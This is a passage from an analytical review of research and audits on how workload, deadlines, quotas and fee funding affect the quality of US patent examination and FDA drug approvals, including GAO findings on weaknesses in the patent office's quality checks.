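Easier applications probably do not explain the rise in grants among senior examiners. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a group of eight to fifteen examiners, and former supervisors told Frakes and Wasserman that they did not judge an application's merits first. Frakes and Wasserman also checked features of an application that the examiner cannot influence. Whether the inventor had already applied in Europe or Japan did not vary meaningfully with the examiner's grade. The share of large companies among applicants rose a little at the lowest grades but was flat from GS-11 on, and most of the rise in grants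 happens above GS-11.

Supervision is harder to rule out. A colleague with full signing authority has to check the work of examiners below GS-14, and the last two promotions remove this check in stages. Examiners might then grant more patents because they are supervised less. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rise at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision, though they accept that supervisors may informally relax their checks. They add that a shirking examiner would have no particular reason to make fewer obviousness rejections. This second reply is not very convincing, because obviousness rejections take the most work, which gives a shirking examiner a reason to avoid them.

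The step from GS-12 to GS-13 is probably the cleanest test of the effect of time. It brings no new right to sign decisions, and it comes at a stage when examiners often spend more than a year in a grade. Their hours fall by 13%, and the grant rate rises by 3.3 percentage points, or 1.7 after adjusting for experience. Less time therefore seems to raise the grant rate, but lighter supervision may account for part of the full 10-point rise up to GS-14.

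### What doubling the time would cost and save

Frakes and Wasserman also estimated that an extra hour per application lowers the grant rate by 0.5 to 1.4 points, depending on what else they control for. The average in their data was about 17 hours, so doubling it would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 points and prevent 40,000 to 100,000 patents a year. This assumes that the seventeenth extra hour lowers the grant rate as much as the first, which is unlikely if examiners find the easy defects early. Giving every examiner the hours of a GS-7 examiner is a more modest change and closer to what they observed. They estimated that it would lower the grant rate by 14 points and prevent 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year, using the higher of their two estimates for the effect of grade.

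In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman used such estimates to redo the calculation Lemley had used to defend quick examination. Their data now covered 3.9 million applications, running to 2017. They estimated that doubling examination time would reduce the number of patents by 27%, or about 80,000 a year, whereas Lemley had guessed 10%. They estimated the following costs and savings for one year's applications, discounting future savings at 3% a year.

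| Item | Effect of doubling the time | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners' pay and related costs | 7.7 million more hours | $660 million cost |
| Patent lawsuits | 2,436 fewer cases of a patent going to court, of 5,561 | $491 million saved |
| Challenges at the appeal board | 272 fewer, of 378 | $112 million saved |
| Lawyers' work on applications | 0.56 fewer rounds of review per application | $301 million saved |

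The savings come to $904 million, while the extra hours would cost $660 million. Lawsuits and appeal board challenges account for only $603 million of the savings, so the total exceeds the cost only if it includes savings in lawyers' work on applications, the least certain item in the table. That estimate comes from the finding that GS-14 examiners issue about half a decision more per application than GS-7 examiners do. Frakes and Wasserman themselves "heavily discount" it because of doubts about the method, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'*.

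The other savings are uncertain too. With a discount rate of 7% instead of 3%, having fewer lawsuits and board challenges would save about $502 million in total. On the other hand, the $491 million estimate for lawsuits assumes that little money is at stake in most of them. Before discounting, the saving on lawsuits could range from $432 million to $2.3 billion, depending on how much money is at stake. There are so few board challenges that the estimated fall in their number has a wide margin of error.

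Part of the disagreement with Lemley is about applicants' legal bills. Lemley assumed that doubling examination time would double these bills, which made up much of the cost of the reform. Frakes and Wasserman found little evidence that each round of examination would cost more, and some evidence that there would be fewer rounds. If Lemley was right about the bills, doubling the time would be much harder to justify.

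These sums leave out the costs of invalid patents to everyone else, such as higher prices and research that competitors abandon. Nobody has a good estimate of those costs, but they could easily be larger than the legal bills. They are a better reason to give examiners more time than a narrow surplus that depends on how many letters lawyers write.

Gene Quinn, the patent attorney who founded IPWatchdog, objected that it is irrational to expect perfection from a process that costs an applicant $10,000 to $20,000, when a challenger may spend over $1 million attacking the patent. Doubling the effort would indeed not make a patent safe from an attack on that scale, but the estimates require only that examiners with more time refuse some applications they would otherwise have granted, as the promotion study found.

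Quinn also asked how the office would find the people, since it already struggles to hire and keep good examiners. This problem is more serious because doubling the time without reducing output would take about twice as many examiners, and without new staff the queue would grow. The estimates also come from people the office had already chosen and trained. Jotwell's reviewer raised the same doubt and noted that $660 million looks low beside the nearly $3 billion the office was spending on patents.

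IPWatchdog's article also questioned the idea of a bad patent, because Supreme Court decisions in the 2010s changed what counts as a patentable invention. This objection applies less to the promotion study, because each examiner faced much the same law shortly before and after a promotion.

Frakes and Wasserman suggest reducing examiners' time per review less steeply with each promotion, rather than doubling everyone's time. GS-14 examiners complete about 59% of all reviews and have the least time for each, so extra hours would probably do the most good there. Jotwell's reviewer pointed out that a small increase in time is also more likely to pay for itself than a doubling.

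### How fees paid on grant reward granting

The patent office as a whole may also have a financial reason to approve. In fiscal 2016, examining an application cost the office about $4,200 on average, but a large company paid only $1,600 in examination fees, and smaller applicants paid less (The Hamilton Project, *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, 2017, a summary of proposals by Frakes and Wasserman). An average application from a large company therefore left the office about $2,600 short, which it could recover from the applicant only by granting a patent and collecting the issue and renewal fees.

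Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, tested whether fee income influences the office's decisions to grant patents. They used a law that, from 1991, made the office depend almost entirely on fees. Because inventions and patent law also changed over those years, they compared changes in grant rates across kinds of patents instead of relying on the overall change. Patent owners in some technologies nearly always renewed, so grants there brought in more fees. Grants to large companies also brought in more than grants to small ones, which then paid half price.

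Suppose, as a made-up example, that after 1991 the grant rate rose by 6 percentage points in fields with high renewal rates and by 2 in the others. The 2 points would reflect changes across the whole office, and the remaining 4 would be the estimated effect of the fees. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Frakes and Wasserman found that the office did favor large companies after the change, as well as technologies with high renewal rates. This bias was more likely to appear when the office seemed short of money. They concluded that the office leaned toward granting patents when it could not otherwise cover its costs, rather than always trying to collect as much as possible. Wasserman later told the Senate that the incentive should disappear when fees cover the office's expenses. If so, the reserve the office has since built up should help. The result also suggests that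 Congress may have harmed small inventors by giving them a fee discount, because the office earns less from their patents.

The law changed only once, and for every field at the same time, so anything else that raised grant rates in high-renewal fields during the 1990s would look like an effect of fees. Those fields may also have been producing better inventions, since owners renew patents that are worth something. Finding the same bias toward large companies makes coincidence less likely, but large companies can also afford better lawyers, and that advantage could have grown over the same period.

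A further problem is that the office funds today's examinations partly with renewal fees on patents it granted years ago. If applications surge or owners stop renewing, costs can exceed income. *The Failed Promise of User Fees* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) found that when this happens, the office favors some technologies with higher grant rates, shorter waits or both. Only the higher grant rates imply wrong decisions. An office that examines profitable applications first may be unfair to other applicants, but it can still judge every application correctly. The study is therefore stronger evidence that money affects the office's behavior than that it lowers the standard for a patent.

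### Repeat applications and the backlog

The office could have a reason to grant too many patents even if fees covered all of its costs. Rejected applicants can keep refiling, whereas a grant ends the office's work on an application. In *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2015) reported that close to 40% of a backlog of more than 600,000 applications were repeat filings. An office falling behind could shorten its queue by granting more patents early.

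They tested this with data on all 4.7 million applications over about twenty years, using the same kind of comparison as in the fee study. Applicants in some technologies had long tended to file again after a rejection, while those in others had mostly given up. If the office was granting patents to avoid repeat work, the grant rate should have risen more in the technologies with frequent refiling once the office no longer had the resources to keep up.

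Frakes and Wasserman found extra granting in fields with many repeat filings, including software, communications, medical instruments and genetics. These fields began to diverge from the others in the mid-1990s, when the backlog started to grow considerably each year, according to a passage from their work quoted in Techdirt's *Shocked, Shocked To Learn The Patent Office Is Structurally Designed To Approve* (2017). The timing matters because a difference that had always existed would not be evidence of the backlog's effect.

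However, software and genetics also grew quickly in the 1990s, and the courts became more willing to accept software patents. Frakes and Wasserman's checks included changes in patent law, but a comparison between whole industries over two decades cannot rule out every other cause. The promotion study is more reliable in this respect because it compares thousands of individual examiners before and after their own promotions, which came in different years.

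The effects of the backlog and of fee funding are also difficult to separate. A grant both saves the office a repeat examination and brings in fees, and the backlog began to grow only a few years after the switch to fee funding. The studies' results may reflect a single tendency to grant more patents when resources are short, rather than two separate effects. The studies also come from the same two researchers, so their results confirm each other less strongly than results from separate teams would.

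This may not matter much for policy, since some of the remedies overlap. Frakes and Wasserman propose raising examination fees until they cover the cost of examination and abolishing the issue fee. Renewal fees would continue, because they encourage owners to give up patents they no longer need, but the money would go into a separate fund to help small applicants. Schankerman and Schuett also favor charging more at the start, but because it deters weak applications. Wasserman (2012) had already warned the office that its proposed fees would leave it unnecessarily dependent on money it receives only after approving a patent.

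To deal with the backlog, Frakes and Wasserman propose letting each applicant file again only once. The proposal does not ban repeat filings altogether because, as the Hamilton Project notes, they can be useful in fields such as biotechnology, where an applicant may need to refine the claims gradually. The office tried to limit repeat filings in 2007, but there were doubts about its authority to do so, and a new attempt might need an act of Congress.

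## Statistical studies of drug approval: deadlines and fees

A patent examiner has a set number of hours per application, whereas an FDA reviewer works toward a deadline under the 1992 user-fee law. Some researchers have asked whether drugs approved just before the deadline are less safe. Others have asked whether the fee-funded system as a whole, which made approval much faster, has harmed patients. Drugs approved just before the deadline could be less safe even if the system as a whole has not harmed patients.

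### How approvals bunch before the deadline

The FDA aims to decide within six months on priority drugs, which have no satisfactory alternative or improve significantly on existing ones. For all other drugs, which it calls standard, the limit was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) points out that the law did not require the FDA to finish reviews in two or three months or to eliminate the occasional two-year review. A decision in the last week before the deadline counted as much toward meeting it as one made half a year earlier.

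Carpenter and colleagues (2012) examined how this affected the timing of 1,034 approvals of new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient the FDA had not approved before, between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved, adjusting for the size of the FDA's staff and for which company had applied. The table gives their estimates for standard drugs, relative to the study's baseline.

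| Month of review | With a 12-month deadline | With a 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When Congress moved the deadline from month 12 to month 10, the peak in approvals also moved two months earlier. Under the 10-month deadline, the FDA approved no standard drugs in months eight and nine. Changes in the drugs themselves are unlikely to explain a shift of exactly two months.

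The drop after the deadline is less clear. Under the 10-month deadline, the differences between month 10 and the two months after it could be due to chance, and the estimate for month 13 is nearly as high as the one for month 10. For priority drugs, the estimate fell from 17.5 in month six to 1.5 in month eight, but it was still 11.1 in month seven, probably because some reviews ran slightly over the deadline.

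Individual approvals follow the same pattern. The FDA received the application for the diabetes drug Avandia on November 25, 1998 and approved it on May 25, 1999, exactly six months later. It also took exactly six months to approve Actos, another diabetes drug, and exactly 12 months to approve the cholesterol drug Baycol, which had the longer deadline.

The model, in which a regulator weighs further study against a bonus for punctuality, predicts this bunching. However, Carpenter and colleagues included only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, because data on the others were patchy. Their study therefore cannot show whether refusals also bunch before the deadline.

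### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) were the first to link deadlines to safety, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to a press summary, the FDA had approved 97 of the 313 drugs they studied within two months of the deadline. Severe safety problems later emerged with 14% of those drugs, compared with 3% of the rest.

The FDA was already preparing a rebuttal when the article appeared, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* The agency then released its own data on 314 drugs submitted from 1993 to 2004, with their safety records through the end of 2007. The last row of the table comes from counting the drugs on the FDA's list that had either problem.

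| Later event | Approved in the two months before the deadline (88 drugs) | Approved at other times (226 drugs) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety withdrawal | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) |
| New boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) |
| Either | 13 (14.8%) | 23 (10.2%) |

The FDA calculated that if deadlines made no difference, a gap in withdrawals at least this large would occur by chance about 19% of the time. For boxed warnings, the figure was about 40%. By the usual 5% standard, neither gap counts as evidence of an effect.

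But 11 withdrawals are far too few to rule out an effect. A rough calculation from the FDA's counts puts the odds of withdrawal for deadline drugs at 2.2 times those for other drugs, with a margin of error from 0.7 to about 7. The FDA's data are therefore compatible with deadlines being either harmless or very harmful.

With so few cases, the result depends heavily on how each drug is classified. In the FDA's data, deadline drugs left the market about twice as often as the others. If one withdrawn drug moved into the deadline group, the ratio would rise to three, and if one moved out, it would fall to 1.5. Some drugs are hard to classify because the 1997 law phased in the 10-month limit, which applied to 30% of standard applications in fiscal 1999 and 90% by fiscal 2002. The FDA received the eczema cream Elidel in December 2000 and approved it after 11.9 months, just before a 12-month deadline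 but well after a 10-month one. The FDA put Elidel, which later received a boxed warning, in the comparison group.

The FDA also counted a drug as a deadline approval only if it approved the drug in the first round of review. Four of the six withdrawn drugs in the comparison group needed two or three rounds, so the FDA had at first declined to approve them. Including drugs with known problems in the comparison group may make the deadline drugs look better than they should.

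If the press summary counted the same kinds of problem as the FDA did, the two sides nearly agreed about the deadline drugs (14% and 15%) but disagreed about the others (3% and 10%). Part of the reason may be that they stopped counting at different times. Of the 19 boxed warnings in the FDA's comparison group, 13 date from 2005 or later. Seven of those 13 were for antidepressants and antipsychotics, and the FDA was then adding the same warnings to whole classes of these drugs. Such warnings are weak evidence of how carefully a particular drug was reviewed. At the end of 2004, each group had six new boxed warnings, although the deadline group was less than half the size of the other. That cutoff is arbitrary, and some of the deadline drugs' later warnings also applied to whole classes, but the result could easily change with the date chosen.

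### What held up in the larger study

Carpenter and colleagues returned to the question in 2012 with a longer sample of 337 drugs. They adjusted for the year of submission, priority status, how many drugs for the same disease the FDA had already approved, and how many approvals the company already had. They also gave each of 137 diseases its own baseline, so that a run of approvals for one dangerous disease would not distort the results.

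The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before the deadline as for other drugs, and the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high. Drugs approved just before the deadline also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. Companies discontinued some dosage forms of these drugs more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

These effect sizes are very uncertain. The standard errors imply a range of about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 9 for boxed warnings. The study is good evidence that deadline approvals did worse, but not that they did seven times worse. Carpenter and colleagues also tried other time windows and statistical methods. The results varied, but many showed significantly more problems among deadline drugs and none showed significantly fewer.

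Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the damage from deadlines happens in the last weeks of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and may consult a committee of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an expert committee than drugs reviewed without them. They found weaker evidence that drugs approved just before the deadline were the least likely of all to go before one; the result was statistically significant in only one of two models.

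If they are right, a drug approved in a rush may still deserve to be on the market, but at a lower dose or with a warning that the reviewers had no time to work out. That would fit the extra boxed warnings well, but the withdrawals less well, unless a better label would have kept those drugs in use.

The FDA began to follow the time limits less strictly in March and April 2008, around the time the original article appeared. Earlier data may therefore overstate the pressure that reviewers have faced since.

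### Two studies from 2017

Downing and colleagues (2017) studied 222 drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. A BMJ summary reports that the FDA approved 52 of them within 60 days of the deadline. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the 222 products had at least one safety event. The 123 events included three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 public safety notices. The rate of events was 1.9 times as high for near-deadline approvals as for the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to about 3.

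This is the most useful confirmation of the earlier work because it comes from a separate team and includes many more events. An effect of about two is also easier to believe than one of seven. But many of the added events were milder. A safety notice, for example, may lead doctors only to watch for a symptom.

In the same year, FDA officials Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found no such pattern in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, which studied more than 200 drugs, excluding biologics, submitted since November 1997. According to Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, neither the size of a drug's trials nor how close to the deadline the FDA approved it predicted a later boxed warning or withdrawal. Drugs given priority review, however, were 3.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning, though the officials noted that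 patients with serious diseases can reasonably accept more risk.

This analysis included only 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new boxed warnings, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size that Downing and colleagues found. Two of the officials, Nardinelli and Lanthier, had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter disputing the original study, so their result is not an independent opinion, though that does not make it wrong.

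Schick and colleagues went further and concluded that reviewers could not have foreseen these safety problems and might have been unable to avoid them. Their data do not support so strong a claim. They tested features that are easy to quantify, but a reviewer with another month might notice something harder to quantify, such as an odd pattern in a few patients' liver tests.

### Approvals before year-ends and holidays

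*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) tests whether regulators rush approvals even when no rule requires it. The study covers 3,312 US approvals since 1980 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Regulators also approved far more drugs in the last ten days of a month than earlier in the month.

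Approvals also rose before holidays, but only in countries that celebrate them. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, while those in other countries did not. In the Asian countries, approvals rose before Lunar New Year. The researchers think that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break. Official targets do not explain the December peak, because the FDA reports its output for a fiscal year that ends in September.

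Cohen and colleagues measured safety by counting reports of suspected side effects in the United States and the European Union. They compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than others in both places, although the US estimate is only borderline statistically significant. US drugs approved at the end of a month also had over 20% more reports than others, and European ones had about 8% more.

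They then used December's share of the year's approvals as a measure of workload, since in some years the FDA approved few drugs before December and had to catch up. When that share was 9 percentage points higher, US drugs approved in December had about 10% more reports. This is consistent with busier reviewers making more mistakes. But the measure is rough, because the researchers could not see how many applications were waiting or when the agency refused one.

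The December effect remained after the researchers controlled for how often US doctors prescribed each drug. The results for single weeks look much less reliable. US drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had about 2.4 times as many reports as others, which seems too large a difference for one week of rushing to cause. A stronger reason for doubt is that US drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year had about two-thirds more reports of deaths, although American reviewers have no obvious reason to rush then. A few unusual drugs could easily produce both results. The December and month-end estimates deserve more weight because they rest on many more approvals.

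Cohen and colleagues also estimated the number of deaths. The US and EU regulators together approved an average of 77 drugs each December, and a typical drug approved at another time of year had about 1,200 reports. Twenty percent more reports for each December drug would mean about 18,500 additional reports a year. About 7.6% of US reports involve a death, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raised the total to as many as 9,000. These are deaths that someone suspected a drug of causing, and many more go unreported, so the true number could be far from either figure. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited because a drug arrived sooner. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the haste did more harm than good overall, though there is no good reason for standards to be lower in December than in October. They suggest checking drugs approved in a rush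 once more in January, before they go on sale.

### Whether deadline drugs are simply harder cases

Hard cases could produce the same pattern even if reviewers never rushed. Suppose that safety problems later emerge with 2% of the drugs that are easy to judge and 10% of those that are hard. Careful reviewers might approve the easy drugs in month six and the hard ones in month 10. Drugs approved near a 10-month deadline would then be five times as likely as the others to have safety problems, but a later deadline would not prevent any of those problems.

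Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues found that drugs approved at the deadline had a worse record than both those approved very early and those approved late. This counts against the simple version of the objection, that harder drugs just take more time, because the late approvals should then have had the worst record. Late approvals are not an ideal comparison, though, because many of those drugs reached the market only after the company had supplied more data or fixed a fault.

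There is also some evidence that drugs with long reviews are more difficult cases. Doernberg and colleagues (2025) studied approvals from 2001 to 2019, as described in AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. Among 260 of the more recent drugs, those reviewed for more than 400 days tended to need a first safety action sooner than the rest.

Carpenter and colleagues also compared deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the 1992 law. If drugs that take 12 months are dangerous because they are hard to judge, they should also have been dangerous before there was a deadline at month 12. The result supported their main finding. However, reviews used to be much slower, so a drug approved in month 12 was a fairly quick case in 1985 but an ordinary one in 1995, which weakens the comparison.

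They also used matching, comparing each deadline drug only with drugs that resemble it on features thought to influence the timing of approval. Matching can account for differences that a researcher can see, but not for a reviewer's private doubts about a file, which may be the main reason a decision took so long.

The calendar studies avoid much of this problem, since the time of year does not make a drug harder to judge. Agencies might still save difficult cases for the end of the year, but Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in how they act on the body. Companies might also time risky applications to come due in a busy month, but drugs whose allowed review time ended in December had no more reports than others.

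That last result is also a slight problem for the researchers. Drugs that come due in December should be approved in December more often, so the haste should affect them somewhat. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, so it does little to settle the matter.

The evidence on deadlines is weaker for drugs than for patents because no drug study follows the same reviewers as their time shrinks, as Frakes and Wasserman did with patent examiners who were promoted. But three teams, using different samples and two quite different kinds of deadline, found worse safety records among hurried approvals. If the reason were that these drugs were harder cases, that would have to explain all three teams' findings. Deadlines probably cause some additional safety problems, though perhaps considerably fewer than the 2012 estimates suggest.

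### Faster review and user fees

A quick review might not make the median drug less safe, even if approvals made just before a deadline are riskier. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the fee laws, with most of the effect in the first five years.

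Much of this speed came from hiring. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications submitted from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. The amount of money for staff affected review times much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of how carefully the FDA reviewed a drug, because it includes time the application spent waiting for a free reviewer. Eliminating an eight-month wait can bring approval eight months sooner without reducing the hours spent on review. An approval close to the deadline is a better sign that reviewers ran short of time, though still an indirect one.

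Review speed and closeness to the deadline are separate measures, and a faster review can finish further from its deadline. A standard drug approved in month seven, with three months to spare, was reviewed faster than one approved at the last minute in month 10. In Downing and colleagues' data, near-deadline approvals had nearly twice the rate of safety events of other approvals, while drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others. Some of those quick reviews probably involved drugs with few problems to discuss.

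Studies of the whole system mostly compare drugs from before and after 1992. Berndt and colleagues found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety had not changed. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found no significant change in the rate of boxed warnings either, and concluded that the evidence did not support the critics of user fees.

These results are evidence against a large increase in danger, but such comparisons would miss a moderate deadline effect. In the FDA's data, 5.7% of deadline drugs and 2.7% of the others left the market for safety reasons, or 3.5% overall. If the deadline drugs had been as safe as the rest, the overall rate would have been 2.7%. Reliably detecting a difference between 2.7% and 3.5% would require several thousand drugs from each period, and the FDA's sample of 12 years of applications contained 314. Better staffing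 may also have made other approvals safer and offset part of the harm.

Another weakness of before-and-after comparisons is that many things changed besides the fees. Wolfe (2014), in *The BMJ*, pointed to a new study that found more boxed warnings and safety withdrawals after the law. Regulators had also become better at detecting side effects over those years, which could raise both counts even if the drugs were as safe as before.

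Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, compared individual drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 and found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious side effects, including those that led to hospitalization or death. She controlled for how many people used each drug, how ill they were, how novel the drug was and whether it had already been on sale abroad. Once she also controlled for review speed, the fees themselves made little difference, so any harm from them seems to come from faster reviews.

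Serious side effects are much more common than withdrawals, so a study that counts them can detect smaller differences in safety. This probably explains part of the disagreement with Berndt and colleagues. Such a study is also more easily biased by how the FDA chooses which drugs to review faster. Drugs for dangerous diseases get priority, and the patients who take them are more likely to be hospitalized for reasons other than the drug. Olson's controls reduce this bias but can hardly remove it, because no database records everything that makes a patient frail.

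Faster review may be worth it even if it causes some harm. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee laws was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000. They calculated the gain by estimating the economic value of earlier sales to companies and patients and converting it into years of life, rather than by counting patients saved. The loss leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with a new warning, which far outnumber withdrawn ones. Still, the gain is at least three times the loss, so the omitted harm would have to be large to reverse the result.

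This supports faster review more than it supports strict deadlines. If most of the gain came from having more reviewers, the FDA could keep it while deciding a doubtful case a month late. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain, since nobody has observed the FDA with the additional staff and no deadlines.

Fees can also affect safety by determining what an agency spends its money on. User fees made up 42.5% of the budget of the FDA's drug center in fiscal 2006, according to a committee of the National Academies. The center had hired many more people, but largely to shorten reviews. The committee warned that a lack of resources could make the FDA slower to detect the risks of drugs already on the market, which is where the consequences of a rushed approval would first appear.

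## Audits, surveys and office records on backlog and quotas

Statistical studies can estimate how often rushed reviewers decide differently, but they show less about which parts of the job those reviewers skip. Auditors can ask reviewers what they skip and check how an office grades its own decisions. The most detailed such audits are of the US patent office.

### What examiners told the auditors

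For its 2025 audit, GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 patent examiners. It selected them at random, grouped them by grade and asked every group the same questions. Attendance was voluntary, so examiners with a grievance may have been more likely to come, and someone from their union attended each session. Because the sample was too small for reliable percentages, GAO reported how many groups raised a problem rather than how many examiners had it.

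The examiners said they put output before quality, and one called output "the name of the game". They can earn bonuses for meeting output and timeliness goals, but no similar bonuses for quality. In most groups, examiners said they often do not finish a thorough search for prior art. This fits Frakes and Wasserman's finding that examiners make fewer obviousness rejections after a promotion cuts their time.

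Examiners can ask a supervisor for more time, but all six groups said it was hard to get. One examiner called asking for it "a cardinal sin" in their unit, and another hadn't known it was possible. Examiners in every group also said they worked unpaid hours to meet their goals. Some work through paid leave, which lowers their output goal because the office bases the goal on the hours they officially spend examining.

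GAO did not measure how common this is. If it is common, official hours understate the time examiners spend on an application. Examiners who get less time per application after a promotion may make up some of it in the evenings. The real cut in time would then be smaller than the official one, and each hour actually lost would do more damage than the promotion study suggests.

Some applicants seem to take advantage of the quota. An examiner earns 1.25 credits for the first decision on an application but at most 0.5 for a later one. According to the examiners, some applicants start with very broad claims and rewrite them after the first rejection, when the examiner has little time left. One examiner said the four hours they had for a final rejection were too few to examine a completely new set of claims. Patent office officials gave a more innocent explanation for the rewriting, saying that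 applicants spend more on their claims once they know an invention will sell.

Examiners also complained that some applicants, who must disclose relevant prior art, submit lists too long to read, but this complaint looks weaker. In 2024 the office had a group of experienced examiners make their first decision without looking at the list. According to preliminary results, about 93% of them left the decision unchanged after reading it. Skipping the lists might therefore save time without much harm to decision quality, unless the other 7% mostly involved patents that the examiner would have wrongly granted.

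The office's own surveys, which go to more than 700 randomly selected examiners twice a year, found many of the same problems. In a 2023 survey, examiners said they needed more time because the amount of prior art keeps growing. These surveys strengthen the focus group evidence because they have much larger samples and the office has no obvious reason to exaggerate its examiners' complaints.

Focus groups and surveys can show that examiners cut searches short, but not how many bad patents result, because an examiner who stops early cannot know what another five hours of searching would have found. GAO did not try to find out, and stated that it drew no conclusions about patent quality from its audit.

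### How the quality figures hide errors

The patent office tries to measure quality by having its quality assurance staff check about 12,000 randomly chosen decisions a year, roughly 1% of the total. These are the results for fiscal 2023.

| Legal requirement | Decisions that complied |
|---|---|
| Subject matter the law allows patents on | 98% |
| Newness | 96% |
| Not obvious | 92% |
| Clear description | 94% |
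| All four at once | 84% |

The last figure is lower because different decisions fail on different requirements. The four failure rates add up to 20%, but some decisions fail on more than one requirement, so 16% have at least one error. The office sets a target for each requirement but had none for all four together, so it could meet every target while about one decision in six was faulty.

The sample includes rejections as well as grants, and a decision fails if the examiner wrongly allows or rejects even one claim, so the result does not mean that 16% of patents are invalid.

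The ratings of individual examiners are much less informative. A supervisor must review at least eight of an examiner's decisions a year. The office divides the number of decisions with errors by all the decisions the examiner made that year, including those nobody reviewed. An average examiner makes about 140. If all eight reviewed decisions contain errors, the official error rate is 8/140, or 5.7%, which is below the 6.49% limit, so the examiner passes. To fail, the examiner would need errors in ten reviewed decisions, but fewer than 20% of examiners had that many reviewed in a year.

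Supervisors also don't have to review a random sample of decisions. One examiner told GAO that they could pick which decisions their supervisor saw, and took more care over those. Supervisors can coach an examiner on an error instead of counting it, and several errors in one decision count as one. In fiscal 2023, about 84% of examiners received one of the top two ratings for quality. Coaching may well be better than a penalty for a new examiner, but it makes the ratings nearly useless for measuring whether a heavier workload leads to more mistakes.

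The random checks are better, but they are also biased. GAO found 41 cases since fiscal 2021 in which managers reopened a finished check and changed the result for reasons other than a technical mistake. In 39 of these cases, managers changed the result from an error to no error. The office made more than 40,000 checks in that time, so these changes are too few to affect the overall rate. A larger problem is that hardly anyone looks for errors the checkers missed.

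The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General (2025), in *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent...*, examined error checks on continuing applications, which build on an inventor's earlier ones. At least three other people review any error a checker finds, but no rule requires anyone to look again when the checker finds none, which happens about 82% of the time.

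Suppose that 20 of 100 decisions contain errors. A checker finds 16 of them and wrongly flags two sound decisions. Later reviews clear those two but do not catch the four errors the checker missed. The office then reports that 84% of decisions were correct, when the true figure is 80%.

The office also had a procedure for spotting lenient checkers, but it could not flag anyone because the cutoff, three standard deviations below the average error-finding rate, was below zero. One checker had found obviousness errors in 3 of 231 decisions, compared with about 25 expected at the average rate of about 11%. That checker may have had unusually good decisions to review, but nobody at the office had audited their work to find out.

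Supervisors often left errors uncorrected after the checkers found them. In a random sample of 65 faulty decisions on continuing applications, the inspector general's auditors found 23 that supervisors had not corrected. In ten cases the office issued a patent after its own staff had found that the examiner should have rejected a claim. The published error rates also leave out double patenting, in which an owner gets a second patent on much the same invention. Including it would raise the error rate for continuing applications from about 17% to 25%.

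Errors caused by a missing document are hard for any internal check to find. In the patent office's study of claims that its appeal board struck down, 93% of the grounds relied on at least one document that the examiner did not have. A checker who also misses the document will grade the decision as correct, and an earlier review found that checkers, too, had limited time. The published rates therefore measure faulty reasoning better than they measure searches that ended too soon.

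### The patent office's reply

The office accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed them all as open in January 2026. In a reply published with the audit, the office argued that perfect examination would require higher fees and take so long that inventions would become outdated. It said it already published the rate for all four requirements, and that an overall quality score it used from 2011 to 2015 had hidden the reasons for errors. GAO answered that it wanted a target for the existing rate, not a return to the old score.

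The office also said that it punishes poor work. Since fiscal 2021, more than 500 examiners had faced action over unacceptable quality, and more than 400 of them had left. These figures are good evidence against an old saying, repeated to Congress by a former official, that nobody gets fired for bad work if they do enough of it.

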